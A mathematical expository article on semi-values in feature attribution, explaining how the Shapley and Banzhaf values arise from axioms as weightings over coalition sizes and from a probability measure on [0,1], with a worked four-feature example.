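# Semi-values for feature attribution: the Shapley and Banzhaf values in one weighting framework

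## Scoring a feature by what it adds to subsets of the others

Feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a number for its part in one prediction. If a model puts an applicant's chance of defaulting on a loan at 30%, an attribution method returns one number for income, one for age, one for existing debt and so on, and people often read the numbers as a ranking. Many of these methods work by removal. They hide some of the features, compute the model's prediction from the rest, and record how the prediction changes when one more feature is restored. This change depends on which other features are already present, so the method has to average it over many subsets of the other features, with a weight for each subset.

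A semi-value is a score of this kind whose weights depend only on how many other features are in the subset, not on which ones. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and underlies the popular attribution method SHAP. Another is the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting. Two families, the weighted Banzhaf values and the Beta Shapley values, generalise these. All of them average the same raw differences and differ only in the weights. Each semi-value gets its weights from a single probability measure on the interval from 0 to 1, so one can compare semi-values and work out when they will rank the same features differently.

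### From one prediction to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that gives every subset of the players a number, called its worth. Here the players are the $n$ features of one input $x$. A subset $S$ of them is a coalition, and $v(S)$ is usually the output we would expect from the model $f$ if we knew only the features in $S$. For the full set, this is the model's prediction. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that most models need a value for every feature, so evaluating smaller sets requires choosing a convention for removing the other features.

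The baseline rule fills the gaps from one fixed reference input $b$, an average customer for example. The marginal rule fills them with values drawn from the data, without regard to the features in $S$, and averages the outputs. The conditional rule also averages, but only over values that occur together with what $S$ shows. Writing $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, and $X$ for a random input from the data:

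$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

A fourth convention, the path-dependent rule, applies only to decision trees. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Friedman's older method for drawing partial dependence plots. The rule starts at the root of the tree. At a split on a feature in $S$, it takes the branch that the input takes. At a split on any other feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of the node's training points that went that way. The worth of $S$ is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches. The rule needs only the counts at the nodes, not the training data, and it agrees with the marginal rule when the features are independent.

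The rules can disagree widely, as a small example shows. Suppose two yes-or-no features each equal 1 in half of the data and agree with each other 90% of the time, and the model returns the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline, the second feature adds 0 to the empty subset because the output stays at 0. It also adds 0 under the marginal rule, since the expected output is 0.5 with or without it. Under the conditional rule, it adds 0.4 even though the model ignores it, because a 1 in the second feature makes a 1 in the first very likely and so raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. The path-dependent rule can give either answer. A tree that splits only on the first feature gives 0. A tree that splits on the second feature and then on the first computes the same function but gives 0.4, because the counts below the top split reflect the correlation.

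Which of these rules is right depends on what one wants to know. *InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats the criticism that the baseline and marginal rules overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data, but grants that they have been the easiest to use because they run on the model as it stands. Someone auditing what the model computes could object to the 0.4 for the opposite reason. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that the choice of rule can significantly change the attributions. The field has not settled on one rule. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) tabulates methods that all report Shapley values but remove features by training separate models, sampling uniformly, sampling from the marginal or conditional distribution, or using the tree rule.

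For semi-values, the dispute is over the game $v$, which is chosen before the weights. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it explains (one prediction, say, or the loss over a dataset), and how it summarises each feature's influence. The first two choices determine $v$. The weights of a semi-value are part of the third and are applied to that game, so comparing two sets of weights is informative only if both use the same $v$.

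### What a feature adds, size by size

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain it is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Adding a constant to every worth changes none of these differences. Some authors therefore subtract the average prediction from every worth so that the empty coalition has worth 0. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) does this with the conditional game.

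A small invented game with four features, A, B, C and D, will serve for all the calculations. Its sixteen worths are:

| Features in view | Worths |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| one | A 3; B 0; C 0; D 0 |
| two | AB 8; AC 4; AD 4; BC 8; BD 8; CD 0 |
| three | ABC 10; ABD 10; ACD 11; BCD 8 |
| all four | ABCD 12 |

Feature A has eight marginal contributions, one for each subset of B, C and D. Added to nothing, it brings 3. Added to B alone it brings 8, to C alone 4 and to D alone 4. Added to BC or to BD it brings 2, but to CD it brings 11, and to BCD it brings 4. Sorting these by the size of the coalition and averaging within each size gives the size-class averages. In general, with $s$ for the number of other features in view,

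$$\Delta_s(i) = \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{s}} \sum_{\substack{S \not\ni i \\ |S| = s}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the coalitions of $s$ other features. For A the four averages are 3, then (8 + 4 + 4)/3 = 16/3, then (2 + 2 + 11)/3 = 5, then 4. The same sums for the other features fill the table:

| Feature | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | Shapley value |
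|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 16/3 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 20/3 | 1 | 3.67 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

B is worth nothing on its own, but together with any one other feature it is worth 8. It adds only 1 to A, C and D combined, because those three already reach 11 of the 12. B therefore adds more than A to subsets of size 1 and 2, but less to those of size 0 and 3.

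Every semi-value is a weighted average along a row of this table. The weight on column $s$ is the size weight $w_s$, split evenly over the coalitions in that column, so each coalition gets the coalition weight $p_s = w_s / \binom{n-1}{s}$. Two familiar scores put all the weight on one column. Leave-one-out, which compares the full prediction with the prediction after one removal, uses only the last column; Kwon and Zou cite Zintgraf and colleagues, who used it in 2017. Scoring each feature by itself uses only the first column, and Kwon and Zou see essentially that idea in Guyon and Elisseeff's 2003 work on feature selection. In the example, leave-one-out ranks B last, behind C and D, the solo score is zero for all three, and neither score reflects what B does in pairs.

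### The Shapley value as an equal average

The usual formula for the Shapley value looks more complicated than an average along a row:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big], \qquad s = |S|$$

The factorials hide something simple. Since $\binom{n-1}{s} = \frac{(n-1)!}{s!\,(n-1-s)!}$, the coefficient in front of the bracket equals $\frac{1}{n}$ times $1/\binom{n-1}{s}$. Collect the terms with the same $s$, and the second factor turns each group into a size-class average. What remains is

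$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \Delta_s(i)$$

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, $1/n$, so coalitions of different sizes can have different weights. With four features, there is one coalition of no others and three of one other, so the empty coalition gets 1/4 and each single-feature coalition gets 1/12. In the example, A scores (3 + 16/3 + 5 + 4)/4 = 4.33 and B scores (0 + 7 + 20/3 + 1)/4 = 3.67, while C and D get 2 each. The four scores sum to 12, the difference in value between the full coalition and the empty one. No single column has that property, since the columns sum to 3, 18.33, 17.67 and 9. A ranks first under equal weights, but the Banzhaf value puts B ahead because it gives more weight to the middle columns.

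The formula also gives the average amount that feature $i$ adds when the features are introduced one at a time in random order. Feature $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any of the $n$ positions, which accounts for the $1/n$, and given its position, every set of predecessors of the corresponding size is equally likely. Karczmarz and colleagues criticize the Shapley value on the basis of this reading, because a customer's record has no meaningful order and it is unclear to them why (man, 40) should differ from (40, man). Banzhaf raised a similar objection about voting, which Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, consider a misunderstanding. They are right at least about the arithmetic, since averaging over sizes gives the same number without any mention of order. The more important question is why all sizes should have equal weight.

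### The axioms

The standard answer comes from a list of properties that a score ought to have. Five of them matter here.

Linearity means that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a model that averages many trees, one can therefore score each tree separately and average the results. Symmetry means that renaming the features only renames the scores, so C and D, which are interchangeable in the example, must have equal scores. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition, namely its worth alone, must score that amount. A null feature adds zero to every coalition, so it scores zero. Positivity, which game theorists call monotonicity, rules out negative scores in any game where adding a feature never lowers the worth, as in the example. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to $v$ of all features minus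 $v$ of none.

Machine-learning papers often call the dummy axiom "sensitivity" and the efficiency axiom "completeness". Shapley's own list, set out in the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, had only efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but his efficiency axiom also covered idle players. It applied to any set $T$ of players for which players outside $T$ never affect any coalition's worth, and it required the scores within $T$ to sum to $v(T)$. Adding an idle player to $T$ cannot change this sum, so the idle player gets zero.

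The first four axioms together make a score a weighted average over coalition sizes, and efficiency then requires the weights to be equal. Using other weights means giving it up, so the choice of weights depends largely on whether feature attribution needs efficiency.

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, argues that players' values should add up to the total if the aim is to divide it fairly, but that they need not if each player is only assessing their own prospects. Felsenthal and Machover find the same distinction in voting theory, between power as a share of a fixed prize and power as influence over the outcome, and they blame decades of confusion on people who treated influence as something to divide. Feature scores for a prediction can be used in either way. Karczmarz and colleagues quote an earlier defence of efficiency that uses the example of a model estimating insurance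 premiums, where the scores serve as amounts and are hard to use if they don't add up. The case for efficiency is much weaker when the scores are used only to rank features. Kwon and Zou observe that multiplying all Shapley values by a positive constant breaks efficiency but preserves their order. This is correct but of limited use, since the rescaled scores also break the dummy axiom and the observation doesn't show which other weights would rank features better.

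### A short history

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953, and a year later he and Shubik applied it to voting. Lionel Penrose had already published the rival idea in 1946, measuring a voter's power by how far their chance of ending up on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. In 1952 he doubled the measure, which makes it equal to the chance that the vote is decisive. Felsenthal and Machover recount how his work was forgotten until John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965, although Banzhaf that year proposed only the raw count of situations in which a legislator can change the result. Dubey and Shapley derived the index from axioms in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979).

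In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) dropped efficiency from Shapley's axioms and studied the values that satisfy the rest. They called these values semivalues and showed that they correspond one to one with the probability measures on the interval from 0 to 1. The journal version appeared in 1981. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. Weber's 1988 chapter fixed the set of players and treated a wider class, the probabilistic values, which average a player's marginal contributions under any probability distribution over coalitions.

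Researchers first used the Shapley value to explain models. The IME method applied it to single predictions in 2009 and 2010, and Lundberg and Lee's SHAP made it popular after 2017. Researchers adopted the Banzhaf value more slowly. When Karczmarz and colleagues compared the two values on tree models in 2021, the only earlier Banzhaf studies they found each used a single dataset. In 2022, Kwon and Zou dropped the efficiency axiom for feature attribution and proposed learning the weights from data.

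## How the axioms reduce a score to weights on coalition sizes

A game with four features has sixteen worths, which a score could combine in any way. The axioms restrict these combinations step by step. Weber used this approach in *Probabilistic values for games*, and *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, by Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, extends his proofs from single players to groups. The proofs rely mainly on a few games whose worths are all 0 or 1.

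Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, with the worths shifted as before so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$.

### From worths to marginal contributions

Linearity comes first. For each coalition $S$, take the game with worth 1 at $S$ and 0 everywhere else. Any game $v$ is a sum of these games, each multiplied by $v(S)$. A linear score for feature $i$ must therefore be a weighted sum of the worths:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} a_S\, v(S)$$

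where $a_S$ is the score that $i$ gets in the game for $S$. With four features this leaves fifteen free coefficients for feature A, one for each non-empty coalition. Nothing yet stops A's score from depending on the worth of D alone.

The dummy axiom ties the coefficients together in pairs. The unanimity game of a set $K$ has worth 1 for every coalition that contains all of $K$, and 0 for the rest. If A is not in $K$, A adds nothing to any coalition in this game, so its score must be 0. For $K$ = BCD, only BCD and ABCD have worth 1, which gives

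$$a_{BCD} + a_{ABCD} = 0$$

For $K$ = BC, the coalitions with worth 1 are BC, ABC, BCD and ABCD. The last two cancel by the first equation, so $a_{BC} + a_{ABC} = 0$. Working down through the smaller sets in the same way shows that each non-empty coalition without A has the opposite coefficient to the same coalition with A. The empty coalition can join the pattern because its worth is 0. Writing $p^i_S$ for the coefficient of $S \cup \{i\}$, we get

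$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p^i_S \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

In the unanimity game of $i$ alone, $i$ adds 1 to every coalition, so the dummy axiom gives it a score of 1. The weights $p^i_S$ therefore sum to 1.

That last step needs the full dummy axiom. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) and many other machine-learning papers state only the null-player axiom, under which a feature that adds nothing gets a score of zero. This axiom is enough to produce marginal contributions but doesn't fix their scale, since twice the Shapley value also satisfies it. Efficiency does fix the scale, so the full dummy axiom is needed only when efficiency is dropped.

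### From marginal contributions to size weights

Positivity makes each weight $p^i_S$ non-negative. To see why, let $S$ be a coalition without $i$, and consider the game in which a coalition has worth 1 if it contains $S$ and at least one more feature, and 0 otherwise. Feature $i$ raises the worth only when it joins exactly $S$, because any larger coalition that contains $S$ already has worth 1, and any coalition that lacks part of $S$ still lacks it after $i$ joins. The score of $i$ in this game is therefore $p^i_S$. Since adding a feature never lowers the worth, positivity implies that this score is non-negative.

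Non-negative weights that total 1 form a probability distribution, so the score is now the feature's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition, which is Weber's probabilistic value. It always lies between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. Without positivity, the score can fall outside this range. For example, the size weights 2, −1, 0, 0 satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but they give B a score of −7 in the four-feature example, although B never lowers the worth of any coalition. Marichal and colleagues also show that, with positivity, linearity can be replaced by the weaker assumption that the score of a sum of games is the sum of the scores. This assumption already covers rational multiples of a game, and positivity extends it to real multiples by bounding each one between rational multiples.

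At this point A and B could still use unrelated distributions. Symmetry rules this out. Take a coalition $S$ without $i$ and a coalition $S'$ of the same size without $j$. Some renaming of the features turns $i$ into $j$ and $S$ into $S'$, and it also turns the positivity game of $S$ into that of $S'$. The score of $i$ in the first game must then equal the score of $j$ in the second, which means $p^i_S = p^j_{S'}$. All coalitions of $s$ other features share a single weight $p_s$, whichever feature we are scoring. Collecting terms by size gives

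$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} w_s\, \Delta_s(i), \qquad w_s = \binom{n-1}{s} p_s, \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} w_s = 1$$

Dubey and colleagues reach the same formula by counting dimensions. In the unanimity game of $K$, features outside $K$ score 0 and those inside all have the same score, which can depend only on the size of $K$. At most $n$ numbers therefore determine a score, one for each size of $K$. The $n$ size-class averages are linearly independent scores of this kind, so every such score is a linear combination of them.

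For a fixed $n$, any non-negative size weights that total 1 satisfy these four axioms. A semi-value's weights must also be consistent across different $n$, and the probability measure comes from this condition.

### Efficiency makes the size weights equal

*Shapley-like values without symmetry* (Clark and Montgomery-Smith, 2018) represents a score by a matrix of weights, with one row per player (feature) and one column per coalition. When the scores of all $n$ features are added, the total weight on each coalition's worth is the sum of its column. The score is efficient exactly when the column for the full coalition sums to 1, the column for the empty coalition sums to −1, and every other column sums to 0.

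Take a coalition $T$ of $t$ features, neither empty nor full. Its worth enters the sum with a plus sign once for each of its $t$ members, as the result of adding that member to the other $t - 1$. It enters with a minus sign once for each of the $n - t$ features outside it, as the starting point before that feature joins. The column sums to 0 only if

$$t\, p_{t-1} = (n - t)\, p_t$$

Since $\binom{n-1}{t} = \frac{n-t}{t}\binom{n-1}{t-1}$, this is the same as $w_{t-1} = w_t$, so efficiency makes all $n$ size weights equal. They total 1, so each is $1/n$, and the score is the Shapley value.

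A shorter proof does not assume positivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that, on the unanimity game of a set $K$, the dummy axiom gives 0 to every feature outside $K$, and symmetry with efficiency gives $1/|K|$ to each feature inside. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity then determines the score on every game. For the Shapley value, positivity therefore follows from the other axioms, and it has to be assumed only when efficiency is dropped.

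### Two meanings of "equal weights"

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so with $n$ features, each of the $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other features gets $1/2^{n-1}$. With four features, the total weights on coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 are $1/4$ each for the Shapley value, and $1/8$, $3/8$, $3/8$ and $1/8$ for the Banzhaf value.

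| Other features in the coalition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coalitions | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Shapley: weight $p_s$ on each coalition | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Shapley: weight $w_s$ on the size | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf: weight $p_s$ on each coalition | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Banzhaf: weight $w_s$ on the size | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

In the example, the Banzhaf value of A is (3 + 16 + 15 + 4)/8 = 4.75 and that of B is (0 + 21 + 20 + 1)/8 = 5.25, while C and D get 2.5 each. B overtakes A because three quarters of the weight is now on the two middle sizes.

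The Shapley and Banzhaf values are easy to confuse because the literature uses "marginal contribution" in two senses. Kwon and Zou use it for the average over all coalitions of one size, and write that the Shapley value uses "the same weight for all marginal contributions". *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses it for a single coalition, and describes the Banzhaf value as averaging marginal contributions "uniformly". Both statements are correct, but someone who reads the first in the second sense will compute Banzhaf values and call them Shapley values. The same mistake can occur in code. A program that includes each other feature with probability 1/2 and averages the results estimates the Banzhaf value. To estimate the Shapley value, it must first draw a size uniformly and then a coalition of that size.

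A test on two features won't catch the error, because there is only one coalition of each size and so the two scores are equal. With twenty features they differ widely. The Shapley value puts 92,378 times as much weight on the empty coalition as on any single coalition of nine others. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so the empty one gets 1/524,288 of the total and the coalitions of sizes nine and ten together get 35%.

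### Whether feature scores need to add up

Without efficiency, the scores no longer split the prediction into parts. In the example, the Banzhaf scores sum to 15 instead of 12, so an insurer that used them as surcharges on a premium would charge 3 more than the model's prediction justifies.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, call efficiency the critical axiom for explaining models in general because, they argue, it ties the scores to the quantity under study, whereas the other axioms govern only how the method summarises the worths. But efficiency also constrains the summary, and scores can have the correct total without being individually correct, as their own example shows. A model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which has correlation $\rho$ with the first. They divide the variance of the output among the three features,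 and define a coalition's worth as the share of variance its features explain. The Shapley value gives the ignored feature a share of $\rho^2/4$, which is about 20% at $\rho = 0.9$, even though the shares sum to 1.

Kwon and Zou's scaling argument against efficiency shows that a ranking doesn't need the scores to add up to a fixed total. But efficiency also forces the score to weight every coalition size equally, which does affect the ranking, and whether the resulting order is good has to be tested by experiment. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) cites Kwon and Zou's experiments as evidence that efficiency is unnecessary and even unfavourable.

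*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) raises a different objection, that a fixed total makes rankings less stable. Suppose $m$ scores always sum to the same constant and each has variance $\sigma^2$. When one goes up, the others must go down between them, so the average covariance of two scores is $-\sigma^2/(m-1)$. The difference between two scores then has an average variance of

$$2\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{m}{m-1}$$

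compared with $2\sigma^2$ if they varied independently. The factor is 2 for a pair of features and 1.5 for three, and it is negligible for large groups. The algebra is right, but it's doubtful that the assumptions describe the choice between semi-values. The proposition makes the scores vary by perturbing the input, which generally changes the prediction and with it the total. Efficiency also fixes the total over all features, not over a small group of correlated ones. And scores without efficiency do not vary independently either, because they draw on the same worths.

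Banzhaf values can be rescaled to the right sum, but the scores are then no longer linear, because the scaling factor depends on the game. In the example, the factor is 12/15, which gives A 3.8, B 4.2, and C and D 2 each. To see how linearity fails, suppose a model adds up two trees. The first contributes 1 if D is present, and the second contributes 1 if A, B and C are all present. Rescaling tree by tree gives D a score of 1 and the others 1/3 each. Rescaling the Banzhaf values of the whole model gives D 8/7 and the others 2/7 each. The score of 8/7 also violates the dummy axiom, since D adds exactly 1 to every coalition it joins. In games where adding a feature can lower the worth, the sum of the Banzhaf values and the required total may even have opposite signs, in which case rescaling reverses the ranking.

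Spreading the difference equally also fails, because it breaks the dummy axiom. Subtracting 0.75 from each Banzhaf score in the example restores the sum of 12 and preserves linearity, symmetry and the order, but it would give a non-zero score to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. Only the Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency together, so any repair that restores efficiency but does not produce the Shapley value must break at least one of the other three. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* deliberately gives up both linearity and efficiency to improve rankings.

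### Keeping efficiency and dropping symmetry

Probabilistic values need not satisfy symmetry or efficiency (*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, 2026). Requiring symmetry makes each coalition's weight depend only on its size. Requiring efficiency instead gives the random-order values, which together make up the Weber set.

A random-order value is the average amount a feature adds when it joins the features before it, taken over a probability distribution on the orders. In the order A, B, C, D of the example, A adds 3, B adds 5, and C and D add 2 each. In every order, the amounts sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, because each step starts from the worth that the previous step reached. Any distribution over the orders is allowed, and the uniform distribution gives the Shapley value.

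Weber also proved the converse, that every efficient probabilistic value is a random-order value. To see why, read $p^i_S$ as the probability that exactly the features in $S$ have arrived and $i$ comes next. Without symmetry, the column condition for a coalition $T$ becomes

$$\sum_{i \in T} p^i_{T \setminus \{i\}} = \sum_{i \notin T} p^i_T$$

The left side is the chance of arriving at $T$, and the right side is the chance of leaving it. Since the two are equal at every coalition between the empty one and the full one, we can build a random order step by step, choosing the next feature with probability proportional to its weight at the current coalition. Clark and Montgomery-Smith prove a similar result geometrically. They keep linearity and replace the other axioms with one requirement. If adding players never lowers the worth in a game, each player's score must lie between that player's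 smallest and largest marginal contributions. The efficient scores that meet this requirement form a convex set whose corners are the $n!$ scores computed from a single order.

Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend this freedom as a way to bring in outside knowledge, and they cite Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), who choose the orders to reflect a known causal structure. Without such knowledge, the freedom lets an analyst shift credit arbitrarily. C and D are interchangeable in the example, but the order B, C, D, A gives C a score of 8 and D a score of 0. The uniform distribution has maximum entropy, as Il Idrissi and colleagues point out, so the Shapley value is a natural default when nothing distinguishes the features.

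The Harsanyi set starts from dividends instead of orders. The dividend of a coalition is its worth minus the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it, so it measures the worth that appears only when all its members are present. In the example, A alone has a dividend of 3, and AB has 8 − 3 = 5. BC and BD have 8 each, but BCD has −8, because its worth is 8 and the dividends of BC and BD sum to 16. A dividend-sharing rule splits each dividend among the members of its coalition, in non-negative shares that sum to 1. The dividends sum to $v(N)$, so any such rule is efficient. Equal shares give the Shapley value.

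*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) states that the Weber set lies inside the Harsanyi set. The dividend-sharing rules that define the Harsanyi set always satisfy linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom, but *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) gives examples that fail positivity. Positivity can also fail in this game. If B takes the whole dividend of BD, D takes the whole dividend of BCD, and the members share all the others equally, D scores −7.33 even though it never lowers the worth of any coalition. The scores still sum to 12.

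Il Idrissi and colleagues' best evidence for going beyond Shapley values is a rule called proportional marginal effects, which Il Idrissi developed with Herin and others in 2024. In the variance example, it gives half to each of the two features the model uses and nothing to the one it ignores, whatever the correlation. But the rule derives the probabilities of the orders from the coalitions' worths, so it gives up linearity rather than symmetry. The choice of game also matters, because every semi-value would give the ignored feature 0 under the marginal rule for removing features.

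## From a probability measure to size weights, and back

Linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and positivity do not tie the size weights for four features to those for five. Dubey and colleagues asked for one rule that scores games of every finite size and pays no attention to players who do nothing. They proved that each rule of this kind comes from exactly one probability measure $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and that every such measure gives a rule. A probability measure spreads a total probability of 1 over the interval, either smoothly or in lumps at single points. In a game with $n$ features, the measure gives each coalition of $s$ other features the weight

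$$p_s = \int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-1-s}\, d\mu(t)$$

The weights change with $n$, but $\mu$ stays the same.

### Drawing the coalition in two steps

Suppose each of the $n-1$ other features joins a coalition independently with probability $t$. A particular coalition of $s$ features forms when those $s$ join and the remaining $n-1-s$ stay out, which has probability $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$. The formula averages this probability over $\mu$, so it describes a procedure for scoring feature $i$:

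1. Draw an inclusion probability $t$ from $\mu$.
2. Let each other feature join with probability $t$, independently of the rest.
3. Record what $i$ adds to the features that joined.
4. Repeat, and average the results.

If $\mu$ puts all its mass on $t = 1/2$, every coalition is equally likely and the result is the Banzhaf value. If $\mu$ is uniform, the integral equals $s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$, the coefficient in Shapley's formula.

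In the four-feature example, A's marginal contributions sum to 3, 16, 15 and 4 for coalitions of zero to three others. With a fixed $t$, A therefore adds on average

$$g_A(t) = 3(1-t)^3 + 16\,t(1-t)^2 + 15\,t^2(1-t) + 4t^3 = 3 + 7t - 8t^2 + 2t^3$$

At $t = 1/2$ this curve equals 4.75, which is A's Banzhaf score. Its average over the whole interval is 4.33, which is A's Shapley value. Every other semi-value of A is also an average of this curve.

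Dubey and colleagues restate the procedure with arrival times. Feature $i$ arrives at a time $t$ drawn from $\mu$, every other feature arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, and $i$ gets credit for what it adds to the features already present. If $\mu$ is uniform, all $n$ features arrive in random order, as in the usual reading of the Shapley value. With any other $\mu$, a feature's arrival time is drawn from $\mu$ when we compute its own score, but from the uniform distribution when we compute another feature's score. For A's Banzhaf score, for example, A arrives at exactly 1/2 and B arrives at random, while for B's score they swap. The scores then don't describe a single sequence of arrivals, so they need not add up to the worth of the full coalition.

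### Adding a column that the model ignores

A score that puts all the weight on coalitions of exactly one other feature, however many features there are, breaks the link between different $n$. In the example, it gives A 5.33 and B 7. Adding two columns, E and F, that the model never reads changes no coalition's worth under the baseline and marginal rules for removing features, but it puts A ahead of B. A now has five possible single partners, to which it adds 8, 4, 4, 3 and 3, so its score drops to 4.4. B adds 5, 8, 8, 0 and 0, so its score drops to 4.2.

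To prevent this, compare a game on $n-1$ features with the same game after an idle feature $d$ has joined it. A coalition $S$ of $s$ other features in the small game corresponds to two coalitions in the large one, $S$ and $S \cup \{d\}$. Feature $i$ adds the same amount to both, because $d$ does nothing. Its score stays the same in every game only if the two weights in the large game add up to the one in the small game:

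$$p_s^{(n-1)} = p_s^{(n)} + p_{s+1}^{(n)}$$

where the superscript is the number of features. Carreras and Giménez (2010), in *Semivalues*, call this the Pascal triangle formula. The Shapley weights show why:

| Features | $s=0$ | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Each entry is the sum of the entry directly below it and the one to the right of that.

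*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* lists the condition as a separate axiom, called consistency, which also covers an added feature that contributes a constant amount. The original paper has no such axiom because its set-up already includes the condition. Each game is defined on an infinite universe of players, only finitely many of whom ever affect a coalition's worth. A player's score depends only on the game, so counting an idle player among the participants cannot change any score.

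Consistency is a reasonable requirement for feature attribution because analysts often add and drop columns. What it guarantees depends on the rule for removing features. Under the conditional rule, a column that the model ignores but that correlates with others is not idle in the game, so consistency does not prevent it from changing the other scores.

### Why the weights determine one measure

The last entries of the triangle's rows determine all the other entries. Let $m_k$ be the weight on the coalition of all $k$ other features in a game with $k+1$ features. Adding idle features divides this weight among all the coalitions that contain those $k$ features. So in a game of any size, $m_k$ is the probability that $k$ given other features are all in the random coalition. In particular, $m_0 = 1$.

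Inclusion and exclusion give the rest. With two other features, the chance that neither joins is $1 - 2m_1 + m_2$. In general, the chance that $s$ named features join and the other $n-1-s$ do not is

$$p_s^{(n)} = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1-s} (-1)^j \binom{n-1-s}{j}\, m_{s+j}$$

A list $m_0, m_1, m_2, \dots$ with $m_0 = 1$ therefore defines a semi-value exactly when these alternating sums are non-negative for every $n$ and $s$. It isn't enough for each $m_k$ to be non-negative. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) derives such a list for what it calls consistent semivalues and notes that some lists of non-negative weights don't define a semi-value.

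The mathematician Felix Hausdorff studied the same inequalities in what is now known as the moment problem. The $k$th moment of a measure $\mu$ is the average of $t^k$ over it. His theorem is that a list starting with 1 satisfies all the inequalities if and only if its members are the moments of a probability measure on $[0,1]$,

$$m_k = \int_0^1 t^k\, d\mu(t)$$

and that only one measure has these moments. If we put them into the alternating sum, the binomial theorem collapses it to the integral of $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$, the formula we started from. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, prove the equivalence in this form, for groups of players as well as single ones. Non-negative alternating sums, a unique distribution on $[0,1]$ and valid weights for every $n$ all amount to the same condition.

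One can see where the measure comes from by letting $n$ grow. For each $n$, consider the share of the other features that join, $s/(n-1)$, which takes its values with the probabilities $w_s$. If the coalition has size $s$, the chance that it contains $k$ named features is

$$\frac{s(s-1)\cdots(s-k+1)}{(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-k)}$$

and for large $n$ this is close to the $k$th power of the share. So $m_k$ is nearly the average $k$th power of the share, and the approximation improves as $n$ grows. The distributions of the share settle on a limit whose moments are exactly $m_0, m_1, m_2, \dots$, and this limit is $\mu$. The inclusion probability $t$ is thus the share of the other features that are present when there are very many of them. No second measure can have the same moments, because the moments fix the average of every polynomial, and polynomials come as close as we like to any continuous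 function on the interval.

Dubey and colleagues also give a proof from probability theory. They fix a feature $i$ and assign each of infinitely many potential other features a 1 if it joins and a 0 if it does not. By symmetry, the probability of any finite pattern depends only on how many 1s it contains. Bruno de Finetti showed that every infinite sequence with this property behaves as if we first drew a probability $t$ at random and then tossed independent coins that land on 1 with probability $t$. These are the two random steps of the scoring procedure. De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence, and its conclusion can fail for a fixed number of features.

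### What a fixed number of features leaves open

With three features, the size weight on coalitions of one other feature is

$$w_1 = 2\int_0^1 t(1-t)\, d\mu(t)$$

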